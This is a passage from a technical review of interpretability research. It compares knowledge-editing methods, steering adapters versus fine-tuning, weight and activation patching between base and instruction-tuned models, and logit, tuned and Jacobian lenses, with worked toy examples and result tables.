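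Repeated edits cause broader damage, though some methods withstand far more edits than others. In *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026), ROME had lost all its earlier edits and all accuracy on unrelated facts by the 25th edit, while MEMIT passed the same test on GPT-J without loss. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 10,000 edits on Llama 3 8B. When the edits were applied one at a time, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, a later method designed to preserve existing knowledge, both failed within about 2,000 edits. Applying all 10,000 edits together still worked.

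Liu and colleagues explain this by how far the weights can drift. If each edit ignores the previous ones, the upper bound on the size of the weights grows in proportion to the number of edits. If each edit protects earlier keys, as in AlphaEdit, the bound grows logarithmically. They derive a sequential rule that gives the same weights as making all the edits at once, and its bound does not grow with the number of edits. The rule keeps a running total of earlier keys and corrects only the error that the current weights make on the new fact. The result shows that editing facts one at a time does not have to cause collapse, although the bounds describe the worst case and rounding errors can make the sequential weights differ from the batch solution.

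AlphaEdit is designed to choose ΔD so that kΔD = 0 for every key it should preserve, which would leave the stream unchanged at those tokens. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) points out that the guarantee is approximate, because AlphaEdit estimates the protected keys from a finite sample. Each edit can therefore change the stream slightly at protected tokens, and these changes accumulate.

*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares such edits with a method that leaves the weights unchanged and retrieves relevant new facts as context for the model. The table shows scores for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model after a sequence of edits.

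| | Edited facts | Rephrased questions | Unrelated questions | Questions that depend on the edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No edits | 3.0 | 3.0 | 15.5 | 4.4 |
| ROME | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 46.0 | 35.0 | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| Retrieval | 90.0 | 90.0 | 15.5 | 45.3 |

Retrieval slows the model's answers, but it did better in every column. AlphaEdit's score on unrelated questions is not as bad as it looks, because the unedited model scored only 15.5.

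Ren and colleagues suspect that the damage comes from directions in which a layer's activations normally vary little, so that a shift of ordinary size is very large relative to the usual variation. They found that larger relative shifts were correlated with worse performance for MEMIT and ROME. However, shifts grow and performance falls as edits accumulate, so we would expect this correlation whatever the cause. A large relative shift also doesn't matter if no later component reads that direction, and they don't assume that one does.

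### Small edits to a gated MLP

Knowledge editors usually change only the down-projection, so the immediate shift is exactly mΔD. Ordinary fine-tuning changes all three MLP matrices. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, compare this with steering, using a first-order approximation that ignores products of small changes. For a gated MLP with input h and nonlinear function φ,

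MLP(h) = (φ(hG) ⊙ hU) D

Steering that adds δ to the input changes the output by approximately

[ φ′(hG) ⊙ hU ⊙ δG + φ(hG) ⊙ δU ] D

where φ′ is the slope of φ. Changing the weights changes it by approximately

mΔD + [ φ′(hG) ⊙ hU ⊙ hΔG + φ(hG) ⊙ hΔU ] D

The bracketed parts match if δG = hΔG and δU = hΔU. The term mΔD has no counterpart in the steering formula. In the toy model, no change to the neuron's input can produce the shift (0, 2), because the neuron writes only along (2, −1). A real MLP has enough neurons to write in every direction, so some input shift could usually reproduce the effect of mΔD at any one token, but the shift needed would differ from token to token.

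Steering before the MLP will usually fail to match the gate and up-projection updates term by term, because the same δ has to satisfy both matching conditions and has fewer entries than there are equations in either one. Adila and colleagues therefore slightly understate the difference between fine-tuning and steering before the MLP when they conclude that it is only mΔD.

The approximation is also accurate only for small changes. For example, a neuron that multiplies a gate of 1 by a value of 2, and outputs 0 whenever the gate is negative, has an activation of 2. If an edit lowers the gate by 3, the first-order formula gives an activation of −4, but the true activation is 0. If an edit instead raises both the gate and the value by 1, the formula gives 5 and the true activation is 6, because the formula leaves out the product of the two changes.

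Gating makes even small weight edits hard to match with a steering vector, because φ and φ′ depend on the token. The same ΔG has its full effect where a gate is open and almost none where it is shut, so no single steering vector can reproduce both effects. Similarly, the row edit in the toy model shifts the stream by (0, 2) on one token and by nothing on the other, so steering with the average, (0, 1), is wrong on both.

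### Steering after the whole block

Steering after the MLP can supply the missing mΔD. Adila and colleagues steer later, after the whole block, when the MLP's output has been added to the stream, so that the intervention can also account for changes in attention. Adding the fine-tuned model's stream minus the base model's at this point makes the two streams match by definition. The practical question is whether a small trained adapter can predict that difference from the stream itself.

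They support this choice by measuring a small Llama model, where the MLP's output was 40–70% as long as the whole block's output. They take this to mean that steering after the MLP captures at most 70% of the change from fine-tuning, which does not follow, because these lengths are not shares of a whole. In the toy model, the neuron's write (4, −2) is 54% as long as the final stream (8, 2), and the rest of the stream, (4, 4), is 69% as long, so the two add up to more than 100%. And if fine-tuning changed only the neuron's output row, the whole change would be in the MLP's write, whatever its length.

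Their theorem is a better argument. Suppose we adjust an MLP's write with a linear map, then try to get the same result with a linear map applied to the whole stream after the block. The best such map leaves a squared error equal to the part of the adjustments that no linear function of the stream can predict across the sampled tokens, measured as a fraction of their total squared size. So steering after the block works well if a linear function of the stream can still predict what the MLP wrote. It fails if, for example, the MLP moves one token from (4, 4) to (8, 2) by writing (4, −2) and another from (6, 2) to (8, 2) by writing (2, 0). Doubling the MLP's write would shift these tokens by different amounts, but an adapter after the block receives (8, 2) for both and must shift them equally.

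Adila and colleagues trained a small adapter after every block, with 0.04% as many parameters as the model, or 0.02% for the largest model. The table shows average accuracy on six reasoning tasks, in percentage points relative to full fine-tuning. ReFT is an earlier method that also trains low-rank changes to the stream.

| Model | Steering after the block | LoRA | ReFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
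| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.2 | −2.2 | −6.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | −0.7 | −1.7 | −10.9 |
| Qwen 3 4B | −0.9 | +0.8 | −4.7 |

On Llama 3.1 8B, the adapter beat full fine-tuning on several tasks with remarkably few parameters, though LoRA, with about ten times as many as the adapter, did better on Qwen. The results are weaker evidence for the choice of location. ReFT also acts on the stream, so its lower scores must have another cause, such as the tokens it changes or the form of its adapter. Adila and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully separate the effect of steering after the block from that of steering at every layer.

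Similar accuracy also does not show that the adapter reproduces what fine-tuning does inside the model. They also found that linear adapters did about as well as nonlinear ones in models with 1.7 billion parameters or more, and took this as support for their first-order analysis. But that analysis requires the changes to be small, and an adapter can be a linear function of the residual stream and still make large changes.

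### Controlling the old state and the new write separately

Editing a block's output weights changes only its write, while a linear adapter after the block acts on the sum of the write and the state the block received. Adila and colleagues prove that, if the neuron activations stay fixed, neither method alone can adjust the write and the received state independently, but the two methods together almost always can.

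Suppose a one-dimensional block receives x and writes ReLU(x), so its output is x + ReLU(x). We want 2x + ReLU(x) instead, which doubles the old state and keeps the write. For x = 1 the output should change from 2 to 3, and for x = −1 it should change from −1 to −2. Rescaling the write has no effect at x = −1, because the write is zero there. Rescaling the sum would require a factor of 1.5 at x = 1 and 2 at x = −1. Halving the write and then doubling the sum gives the right output for every x. In a full network, fine-tuning could also change the neurons' input weights or the layers that produced x, so the proof applies only to editing one output matrix, not to fine-tuning in general.

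This suggests training both kinds of change together. When Adila and colleagues did so naively, LoRA and the adapter learned largely the same shifts, so they restricted the adapter to directions perpendicular to those the LoRA update writes. They report gains of up to 3.8 percentage points over either method alone. That figure appears to come from one reading task, on which joint training scored 88.5% and LoRA 84.7%. A larger LoRA, with slightly more parameters than the joint method, scored 88.4% on the same task. Over nine combinations of model and task, joint training beat the larger LoRA five times, tied once and lost three times, with a biggest gain of 0.6 points. Separate control does distinguish the two kinds of intervention, but it had little effect on accuracy in these tasks.

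## Comparing activation and weight replacement in paired models

Patching an activation can restore a behaviour without showing which weights produce it. If one version of a model has the behaviour and another lacks it, researchers can test the weights directly by copying some from the first to the second. Sun and colleagues do this with a base model and its instruction-tuned copy. Their method, Weight Patching, replaces the weights of one head or neuron in the base model with those from the tuned copy. They also replace the same unit's activation and score both changes on the same scale.

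Both kinds of replacement have precedents. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) introduced cross-model activation patching, which runs two models on the same input and copies activations from one into the other. When the outputs of one group of attention heads were copied from either of two fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B into the original, the original tracked entities in a text as well as the fine-tuned version did. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) swaps the states of a whole layer in the same way. For weight replacement, Nief, Reber and colleagues credit Panigrahi and colleagues, in *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025), with finding small sets of fine-tuned weights that recover a tuned model's performance when put into the base model.

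### One scale for both replacements

Take the instruction to write entirely in capital letters. Sun and colleagues run the tuned model on several hundred prompts that contain the instruction and on the same prompts without it. They record the stream at a fixed token position and average the differences. With zₗ(x | M) for the stream of model M after layer l on input x, this gives one vector per layer:

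vₗ = average of [ zₗ(prompt with instruction | tuned) − zₗ(prompt without it | tuned) ]

They then steer the base model with each of these vectors and keep the layer where steering comes closest to the tuned model's behaviour. This anchor layer is by default layer 17 of 28 in Llama 3.2 3B, 20 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and 27 of 40 in Llama 2 13B. Its vector v becomes the measure of whether a model has formed the instruction internally:

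F(M, x) = sim( z(x | M), v )

G(x) = F(tuned, x) − F(base, x)

restored fraction = average over x of [ F(changed base, x) − F(base, x) ] / G(x)

A fraction of 1 means the change closes the whole gap between the models. The input stays the same, and only the weights or activations differ. Sun and colleagues prefer this internal measure to the model's text because an instruction has to govern a long answer, and the next token alone is little evidence of whether it does. They never define sim, though they describe it elsewhere as a projection. Dividing by each input's gap also gives a lot of weight to inputs on which the two models barely differ.

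For an example in which the two scores differ, let the toy model be the tuned copy. The base model has the same weights, except that the head's output row is (−1, −3) instead of (1, 3). The base model's stream after the head is then (2, −2). The neuron's activation is 0, so the stream ends at (2, −2) instead of (8, 2). If F is the first coordinate, the gap between the two models is 6.

| Replaced in the base model | Final stream | Gap restored |
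| --- | --- | --- |
| Head's weights | (8, 2) | 100% |
| Head's write | (8, 2) | 100% |
| Neuron's weights | (2, −2) | 0% |
| Neuron's write | (6, −4) | 67% |

Fine-tuning did not change the neuron's weights, so replacing them has no effect. Its output differs between the models only because the neuron reads the head's output, yet patching its activation accounts for two thirds of the gap. In general, weight replacement applies a unit's tuned weights to the base model's stream, while activation patching inserts the output those weights produce from the tuned model's stream. The difference between the two scores reflects all the changes upstream of the unit.

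A weight swap can also miss a change that matters. Suppose fine-tuning had also changed the neuron's output row from (2, −1) to (2.5, −1), raising the tuned model's score from 8 to 9. Restoring the old row in the tuned model would lower the score to 8 again, but copying the new row into the base model would have no effect because the neuron's activation there is 0. Swapping single units into a base model therefore favours units that work without changes elsewhere in the model. Early units are more likely to do so because little comes before them.

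### What they swap, and how they estimate the effect

For an attention head, Sun and colleagues swap the query weights and the head's block of the output matrix. For a neuron, they swap its gate column, up-projection column and down-projection row. They leave out the key and value weights, which heads often share. They do this even in Llama 2 13B, where each head has its own.

The comparison is uneven because the activation patched for a head depends on the tuned model's query, key and value weights, while the weight score covers only some of them. If fine-tuning changed what a head copies by changing its value weights, activation patching would detect the change but the weight swap would not.

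Swapping neurons one at a time is slow, since even the smallest of the three models has about 229,000. So they estimate each effect from the gradient of F in the base model:

estimated fraction = average over x of [ Σₚ Δθₚ · ∂F/∂θₚ ] / G(x)

where p runs over the unit's weights and Δθₚ is the tuned value minus the base value. One backward pass per batch gives the gradients for every unit at once. The table compares the top units by this estimate with the top units by exact swaps.

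| Model | Shared among top 20 heads | Shared among top 1,000 neurons | Time for exact neuron scores | Time for estimates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 66% | 80% | 25 hours | 6 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68% | 53% | 5.6 days | 5 seconds |
| Llama 2 13B | 66% | 49% | 20 days | 28 seconds |

Two random sets of 1,000 neurons would share less than 1% of their members, so the estimate is informative. But on the largest model, it gets half of the top neurons wrong. Sun and colleagues ran exact neuron swaps only in a limited set of cases, so most of their results about neurons depend on the estimate.

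First-order estimates can fail badly. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, used one to predict how removing each layer of Pythia-70m would change its loss, and the predictions had a correlation of only 0.05 with the measured effects. Integrated gradients, which averaged the gradient over 32 steps between the two activations, raised the correlation to 0.98. McCann attributes the failure to the gradient of the loss being close to zero at the end of training, which leaves mostly noise. This problem doesn't necessarily affect Weight Patching, which uses the gradient of the similarity to v, a quantity the base model was never trained to minimise. But both estimates may also be inaccurate if the change, Δθ in Weight Patching, is too large for a first-order approximation.

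### Shallow neurons and middle-layer heads

On the capital-letters task in Llama 3.2 3B, activation patching ranks heads in the middle layers and nearby neurons highest, while Weight Patching ranks neurons in shallow layers highest. The two methods' top-ranked units hardly overlap, and Sun and colleagues found the same split in the two larger models.

They then tested the top-ranked heads and neurons in groups. Removing a few of the heads that activation patching ranked highest made the tuned model much worse at the task, but copying those heads' weights into the base model recovered little of the tuned model's performance. Removing the neurons that Weight Patching ranked highest did more damage, and copying their weights recovered far more. Across six tasks, copying the top 5% of heads and neurons recovered a substantial part of the tuned model's performance, and sets chosen by Weight Patching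 did better than those chosen by activation patching.

Sun and colleagues conclude that shallow neurons create the signal that an instruction applies, middle-layer heads collect and route it, and late neurons turn it into text. The late neurons come after the anchor layer and can't affect v there, so the researchers scored them by how close they bring the base model's next-token probabilities to the tuned model's. The important heads attend much more to the instruction's tokens in the tuned model than in the base model, which supports their routing role.

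The group tests are good evidence that the shallow neurons matter. The evidence that heads only route the signal is weaker, because the heads were placed in the base model without their tuned keys and values, which could explain why they recovered little. The preference for shallow layers may also be partly due to the bias towards early units shown in the toy example.

Another check is less independent than it looks. Sun and colleagues took the 20 heads that activation patching ranked highest. For each one, they looked for the 200 earlier neurons whose weight changes would most help that head's input raise F. They then compared these neurons with the ones that Weight Patching had ranked highest directly.

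| Model | Overlap for the best head | Average over 20 heads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 34% |
| Llama 2 13B | 54% | 37% |

These are averages over six tasks. For single tasks, the best head's overlap reached 78% and the 20-head average fell as low as 21%. Using 5,000 neurons instead of 200 made little difference. The overlaps are far above chance, but some overlap would be expected just because both rankings are based on the same weight changes multiplied by gradients of the same F. By the chain rule, a neuron's tracing score is the part of its first-order score that goes through the head's input.

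Sun and colleagues recovered much of the full ranking of neurons when they ranked them by the change in gate weights alone or in up-projection weights alone, but much less when they used the down-projection alone. Choosing neurons by gate and up-projection together restored the most behaviour. Changes to these weights don't alter a neuron's output direction, so instruction tuning seems to work mainly by changing when existing neurons write to the residual stream, and much less by giving them new directions to write. Knowledge editors such as ROME, by contrast, change only the down-projection.

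Sun and colleagues say that these neurons are the "source" of instruction following only relative to the pair of models and the size of the units. The method can't locate anything the base model can already do, because that involves no difference in weights. Scoring neurons one by one also fits poorly with their finding that performance collapses abruptly once enough of the shallow neurons are gone, although no single neuron accounts for the collapse. The neurons also differ between tasks, and copying the top 2,000 for one task usually restored that task best.

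The choice of v could also affect the results, since every upstream score depends on it. On the capital-letters task in Llama 3.1 8B, scoring by closeness to the tuned model's output probabilities instead of similarity to v selected nearly the same heads and neurons. This is reassuring, but it covers only one task and one model.

Weight swaps can also show that late layers matter. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned four models on facts about films, many of them invented, and then switched between base and tuned weights from token to token. Using the tuned weights only at the first actor's name and at the last token before the answer recovered nearly all of the new knowledge, while using them only at the other tokens recovered almost none. At the last token, the MLPs in the final layers were important for recovering the knowledge. Nief and colleagues swapped weights for much the same reason as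 Sun and colleagues, to separate components that retrieve a fact from those that pass it along.

### Merging models with the scores

If the scores find the weights that carry a skill, they should help combine models with different skills. Sun and colleagues merged versions of Llama 2 13B specialised in instructions, code and mathematics. For each head or neuron, expert k gets the share

αₖ = max(sₖ, 0) / Σⱼ max(sⱼ, 0)

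where sₖ is its score on that unit, and all experts get equal shares if no score is positive. The merged unit's weights are the base weights plus each expert's change multiplied by its share.

The merged models had the best average over six benchmarks in three of four combinations. One benchmark, IFEval, is a set of instructions that a program can check. The localisation experiments also took their tasks from IFEval, and the last two columns give the averages without it.

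| Experts | Weight Patching, six benchmarks | Best earlier method | Weight Patching, without IFEval | Best earlier method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code and instructions | 37.8 | 34.5 | 34.5 | 34.8 |
| Code and mathematics | 33.2 | 33.7 | 34.9 | 35.7 |
| Instructions and mathematics | 37.7 | 36.7 | 37.6 | 37.9 |
| All three | 37.8 | 37.0 | 36.9 | 38.1 |

When IFEval is excluded, an earlier method scores higher in every comparison. The gain on IFEval is large but hard to interpret. The merged code and instruction model scored 54.0, while the instruction expert used to build it scored 35.5. Preserving the expert's important weights can't by itself explain a result 18 points above the expert. The merging results show that the importance scores are useful for instruction following, but add little evidence that they indicate where a skill is stored.

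### Why a common starting point matters

Every score above compares a residual stream vector from one model with a direction taken from another, and a swapped neuron reads from and writes to a stream it wasn't trained in. This works only if the two models share a coordinate system. Sun and colleagues require the models to have the same architecture, but that doesn't guarantee a shared coordinate system.

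A model and its rotated copy have the same architecture and give the same output on every input, but Weight Patching would show a difference between them. If we move the neuron from the quarter-turned toy model into the original, it applies read weights of (−1, 1) to the input (1, 1), so its activation is 0 and it writes nothing.

Nothing forces two models trained from different random weights to use the same frame. RMSNorm's gains narrow the options because they act on each coordinate separately. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) proves that if the gains differ between coordinates and are not folded into the neighbouring weights, the only rotations and reflections that RMSNorm allows are those that reorder coordinates and flip their signs. This still leaves eight possible frames for the toy stream and an astronomical number for a stream of 4,096 coordinates.

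A fine-tuned model, by contrast, starts with exactly the base model's coordinate system. To change it, all the matrices that read from or write to the residual stream would have to rotate together. Such a rotation doesn't change the loss, so the gradient has no component along it. Noise and the optimiser's rescaling of gradients could still make the coordinate system drift, but we expect little drift over a short run with small steps.

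Two models with a common starting point may not share a coordinate system if a long training run separates them. McCann compared Pythia-70m at training steps 3,000 and 143,000. A sparse autoencoder explained 91% of the variance in the activations it was trained on, but it scored −0.86 on the other checkpoint, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. Fitting one rotation between the checkpoints raised the score to 0.73. In a much smaller model, the scores between steps 30,000 and 58,000 were 0.90 to 0.95 without any rotation. The assumption of shared coordinates is therefore safest when the second round of training is brief and comes late.

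### Moving directions between base and tuned models

The best evidence that Sun and colleagues' paired models share a coordinate system comes from the steering they use to choose the anchor layer. Adding vectors from the tuned model to the base model brings it close to the tuned model's performance, even though the base model often scores near zero on these tasks without steering. With Llama 3.2 3B, the steered base model did slightly better than the tuned one at adding a title and at avoiding commas.

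They report this for only six IFEval tasks because the vectors for the others were too weak to use, so their results cover only behaviours for which a tuned direction works in the base model. An excluded task may have failed because the frames differ there or because no single direction captures the behaviour, and steering alone can't distinguish these explanations.

The steering procedure comes from *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024), which also steered the base versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B with vectors from the instruction-tuned versions. In the 2B model, these vectors worked better than those from the base model itself. That would be very unlikely if the two models' coordinate frames differed much, and it suggests that the tuned model represents instructions more clearly along directions the base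 model can already use.

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) patches part of a fine-tuned model's layer 18 state into the base model. Replacing the components along the 16 directions in which the two models differ most recovered about 91–94% of the tuned model's performance. Replacing just the coordinates in the Fourier plane, which has a recognisable geometric structure, raised accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%. The base model's later layers could evidently use the tuned model's activations, but the useful part was not the one with the most interpretable geometry.

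Other transfers are only partly successful. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trains vectors to improve mathematical reasoning, then moves them between the base, instruction-tuned and mathematical versions of a model. In base models, the transferred vectors gave between 28% and 74% of the improvement that the models' own vectors gave. If the models' coordinate systems were unrelated, we would expect roughly no improvement, or harm. The shortfall need not come from a difference in coordinate systems, since a vector trained on one model may also depend on how that model's later layers respond.

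The choice of layers also affects the comparison. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) computes the direction for analogies in base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5. The highest cosine between the two directions over all pairs of layers was 0.94 to 0.97, but the cosine was only 0.17 to 0.46 when both directions came from the layer that worked best in the tuned model. The direction may not have much effect at the best-matching pair of layers. Still, the result suggests that tuning can move a direction to a different layer while leaving it almost unchanged. Sun and colleagues always compare the models at the same layer, so a base model that forms the signal earlier or later would seem to lack it.

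### Models with no common start

McCann also compared nine Pythia-70m models that had the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights. A sparse autoencoder trained on one model failed on the others, and at every site from the third layer on, its reconstructions were less accurate than simply using the average activation. After a fitted rotation aligned the models' activations, it explained 85–99% of the variance. The fitted rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones, and hardly closer than random ones to a reordering of the coordinates.

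Steering vectors moved between these models without a rotation changed the recipient's output 1.8 to 10 times as much as they changed the output of the model they came from. A large effect therefore doesn't show that the transfer succeeded, because a vector in the wrong coordinate system can disrupt a model more than the intended vector steers it.

McCann trained a separate autoencoder on each model and found that their feature directions matched closely in the models' original coordinates, with average cosines above 0.9. This is hard to reconcile with random rotations, which should leave the directions nearly perpendicular. The autoencoders might have kept similar directions whatever they learned if they all started from the same random weights, but this is a guess. The failure and recovery of the transferred autoencoder are better evidence because they test whether one model's directions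 can describe another's activations.

Researchers who move directions between unrelated models, or between models of different sizes, therefore fit a map first:

- *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) learns an affine map, meaning a matrix and a constant vector, from a small model's hidden states to a large one's, and uses it to convert steering vectors.
- *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) learns a similar map from Gemma 2 2B to 9B. Converted vectors for switching the language of the answer worked about as well as the large model's own for some languages and hardly at all for others.
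- *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fits the map on the two unembeddings alone. Vectors from the 1B and 3B Llama 3 models then steered the 8B model in the expected direction in most cases.
- *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (2026) describes each direction by its relation to the activations on a shared set of reference inputs, and rebuilds it in a new model from that model's activations on the same inputs. The new model needs no examples of the behaviour.

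Unrelated models can represent similar things in different coordinates, and a fitted map can often convert between them. Weights are harder to transfer than directions. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) aligns two independently trained transformers with one rotation for the whole stream and a matching of neurons and heads in every layer. The matching is needed because neuron 300 in one model has no particular connection to neuron 300 in the other. Even after a thorough alignment, matched components may have different effects. McCann aligned small bracket-matching models in all these respects, after giving them identical embeddings and output weights. The effect of removing a component in one model still had a correlation of only 0.52 to 0.69 with the effect of removing its counterpart in another.

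## Whether a direction means the same thing at every layer

Sun and colleagues compared their paired models only at matching layers. Other researchers use the same direction at different layers. They decode a middle layer with the unembedding, which the model applies only after the last layer, or they add one steering vector at several layers. Both practices assume that a direction means the same thing at every layer. Under that assumption, if (1, 0) stands for a word just before the unembedding, it also stands for that word twenty layers earlier.

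A direction could plausibly mean the same thing at every layer because the residual stream is a running sum, so a vector added at one layer stays in the stream unless later writes cancel it. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, residual connections should promote some consistency in feature directions, because later layers can refine a representation instead of learning a new one.

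The architecture doesn't guarantee that a direction means the same thing at every layer, however. Components at layer 5 and layer 25 have different read weights, so the same added vector can cause different writes depending on where it enters. The model may also move information from one direction to another. Suppose the first toy coordinate records that a noun is plural, and a later neuron multiplies that coordinate by the row (−1, 1) and adds the result to the stream. Ignoring normalisation, the neuron adds (−4, 4) to (4, 0), giving (0, 4). The second coordinate now records the plural, as it would after a rotation, although the coordinate system hasn't changed.

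### Three lenses for a middle layer

A lens converts a stream vector from a middle layer into probabilities for each word in the vocabulary. Let z be the stream vector after layer l and W the unembedding matrix. The three main lenses are:

- Logit lens: softmax( Norm(z) W )
- Tuned lens: softmax( Norm(zAₗ + bₗ) W )
- Jacobian lens: softmax( Norm(zJₗ) W )

The logit lens skips all the layers after the one it reads. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), this assumes that a concept already lies along the direction it will have at the output. The assumption works reasonably well for GPT-2 but fails badly for some other models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that in more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens's top prediction was often the input token itself.

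"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" proposes the tuned lens as a correction to the logit lens. For each layer, it trains a matrix Aₗ and a constant vector bₗ to make the lens's output match the model's final prediction. This allows the coordinates to differ between layers, as long as a linear map and a constant can convert them. The tuned lens predicts the model's output much better than the logit lens does. But a map trained this way can also learn to use features that merely correlate with the final prediction, without translating the layer's contents into the final layer's coordinates.

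Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found signs of this in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from their company, Anthropic. When the model had to name the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun, the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the network, while their Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". In the first third of the network, the tuned lens's matrix was nearly the identity, and its advantage over the logit lens came from bₗ, which is the same for every input. Better predictions in those layers are therefore not evidence that the tuned lens has learned a change of coordinates.

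The Jacobian lens uses the effect of a small change. A Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of one vector with respect to another. For layer l, Gurnee and colleagues compute

Jₗ = average of ∂z(final layer, token t′) / ∂z(layer l, token t)

over a thousand prompts, all tokens t, and all tokens t′ at or after t. With row vectors, a small shift δ at layer l changes the final stream by δJₗ on average. The lens assumes that this average describes how the model uses a direction in any particular context. Setting Jₗ to the identity gives the logit lens.

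If we hold the normalisation divisor in the toy model at 4 and add (1, 0) to the stream just before the neuron, the neuron's activation rises by 1/4. The neuron then writes an extra (0.5, −0.25), so the final stream shifts by (1.5, −0.25). Adding (0, 1) instead shifts it by (0.5, 0.75). These two shifts are the rows of J. If a word's score is the first coordinate, its logit-lens direction is (1, 0), but its Jacobian-lens direction is (1.5, 0.5), because increasing the second coordinate also increases the first through the neuron. In general, a word with column w in the unembedding has the direction w under the logit lens and Jₗw under the Jacobian lens.

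Gurnee and colleagues tested the lenses on six kinds of prompt for which the model needs an intermediate concept that appears in neither the input nor the output. The Jacobian lens found this concept most reliably on all six, though the logit lens was close to it in reliability on two. Removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the concept also changed the answers to two-step questions about twice as much as removing either other lens's direction.

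### How far directions drift

Belrose and colleagues compared the covariance of the stream's coordinates at different layers of Pythia 12B. The covariance matrices were less alike the further apart the layers were, even with the outlier coordinates excluded. The change is gradual, and a tuned-lens map trained for one layer usually worked almost as well on nearby layers.

Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, tracked individual concepts in 29 models. He defined a concept's direction at each layer as the difference between the average activations on sentences that express the concept and sentences that don't. He then compared the directions at the start and end of a stretch of layers in which the concept becomes easy to distinguish. The average cosine between them was 0.285 over 493 combinations of concept and model. If the direction had not changed, estimation noise would have lowered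 the cosine only to about 0.97.

This is strong evidence that the best direction for detecting a concept changes with depth, but not that the earlier direction has disappeared. Suppose the difference between two kinds of sentence is (1, 0) at an early layer, and later components add (0, 3) to it. The difference is now (1, 3), whose cosine with (1, 0) is only 0.32, even though the original (1, 0) is still fully present. Because Henry estimates each layer's direction separately, his cosines can't show whether the original vector was rotated or a larger vector was added to it.

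The directions for different concepts may rotate together from layer to layer. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) finds that two steering directions keep their relation to each other when compared at the same layer, although each is nearly perpendicular to itself at distant layers. Averaging each direction over layers before comparing the two destroys this relation. One direction, for a risk-taking persona, changed less across layers and kept a cosine of about 0.4 to 0.5 with itself over 14 to 16 layers.

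Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, measured this turning in 12-layer models the size of GPT-2 small. For each step between layers, he fitted one rotation to the stream vectors of ordinary tokens. The same rotations also carried a set of concepts from layer to layer, accounting for 93% of the variance. For the final answer, however, the best rotation over the last layers captured only 38% of the change, and most of the final state was new content rather than a rotated version of the earlier state.

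Oskin also offers a reason why intermediate content stays away from the directions the unembedding uses. Attention averages vectors from many tokens, so if those vectors lay along output directions, the averaging would blend the tokens' predictions. He tested this by tilting the attention heads' value vectors 10 degrees towards the output directions, which raised the loss 64 times as much as a random tilt of the same size. When he applied the same tilts but prevented the averaging across tokens, the ratio was only 1.05. The effect was weaker for large tilts, and all the models were small, but the control supports the explanation well. If the explanation is right, the logit lens misses much of what a middle layer contains because the model predicts better when that content stays away from the output directions.

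### Pushing and swapping words in Gemma

Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, tested the logit and Jacobian lenses by editing with them in the 34-layer Gemma-3-4B. The cosine between the two lenses' directions for the same word, averaged over 203 words, was 0.06 at layer 8, 0.31 at layer 20, 0.51 at layer 27 and 0.79 at layer 33. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues report a cosine of around 0.7 at 58% of the depth, which is equivalent to about layer 20 in Gemma. How early the two lenses begin to agree evidently depends on the model.

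Zahedi and colleagues made two kinds of edit. A push adds a word's direction d to the last token's stream, scaled to the length of the stream vector itself:

z′ = z + ||z|| d

It succeeds if the word becomes the model's top prediction. A swap acts on an earlier token that names something, such as "France", and replaces the part of its stream along the old word's direction o with a part along a new word's direction n:

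z′ = z − (z·o) o + 2 |z·o| n

A swap from France to Japan succeeds if the model answers "Tokyo" when asked for the capital. Activation patching, which copies the token's whole state from a prompt that names the new word, served as a ceiling for the swaps' success rate.

| Task | Logit-lens push works from layer | Jacobian-lens push works from layer | Jacobian-lens swap, best layer | Random edit of equal size | Whole state copied |
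| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Country to capital | 7 | 28 | 73% | 0% | 99% |
| Product to company | 6 | 30 | 45% | 1% | 95% |
| Antonyms | 7 | 22 | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| English to French | 8 | 27 | 1% | 0% | 88% |

Pushing along the logit lens's direction succeeds on at least 90% of items from layers 6 to 8 onwards, while random pushes never succeeded on more than 4% at any layer. This is good evidence for the shortcut, because a vector added near the bottom of the network still has its output meaning at the top, after some 26 layers of further writes.

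The order reverses for swaps. On the first two tasks, swaps with the Jacobian lens's directions did best at layers 20 and 21, where swaps with the logit lens's directions succeeded on only 2% and 16% of pairs. The heads and neurons that compute a country's capital therefore respond to a different direction for "Japan" from the one the unembedding uses to output "Japan".

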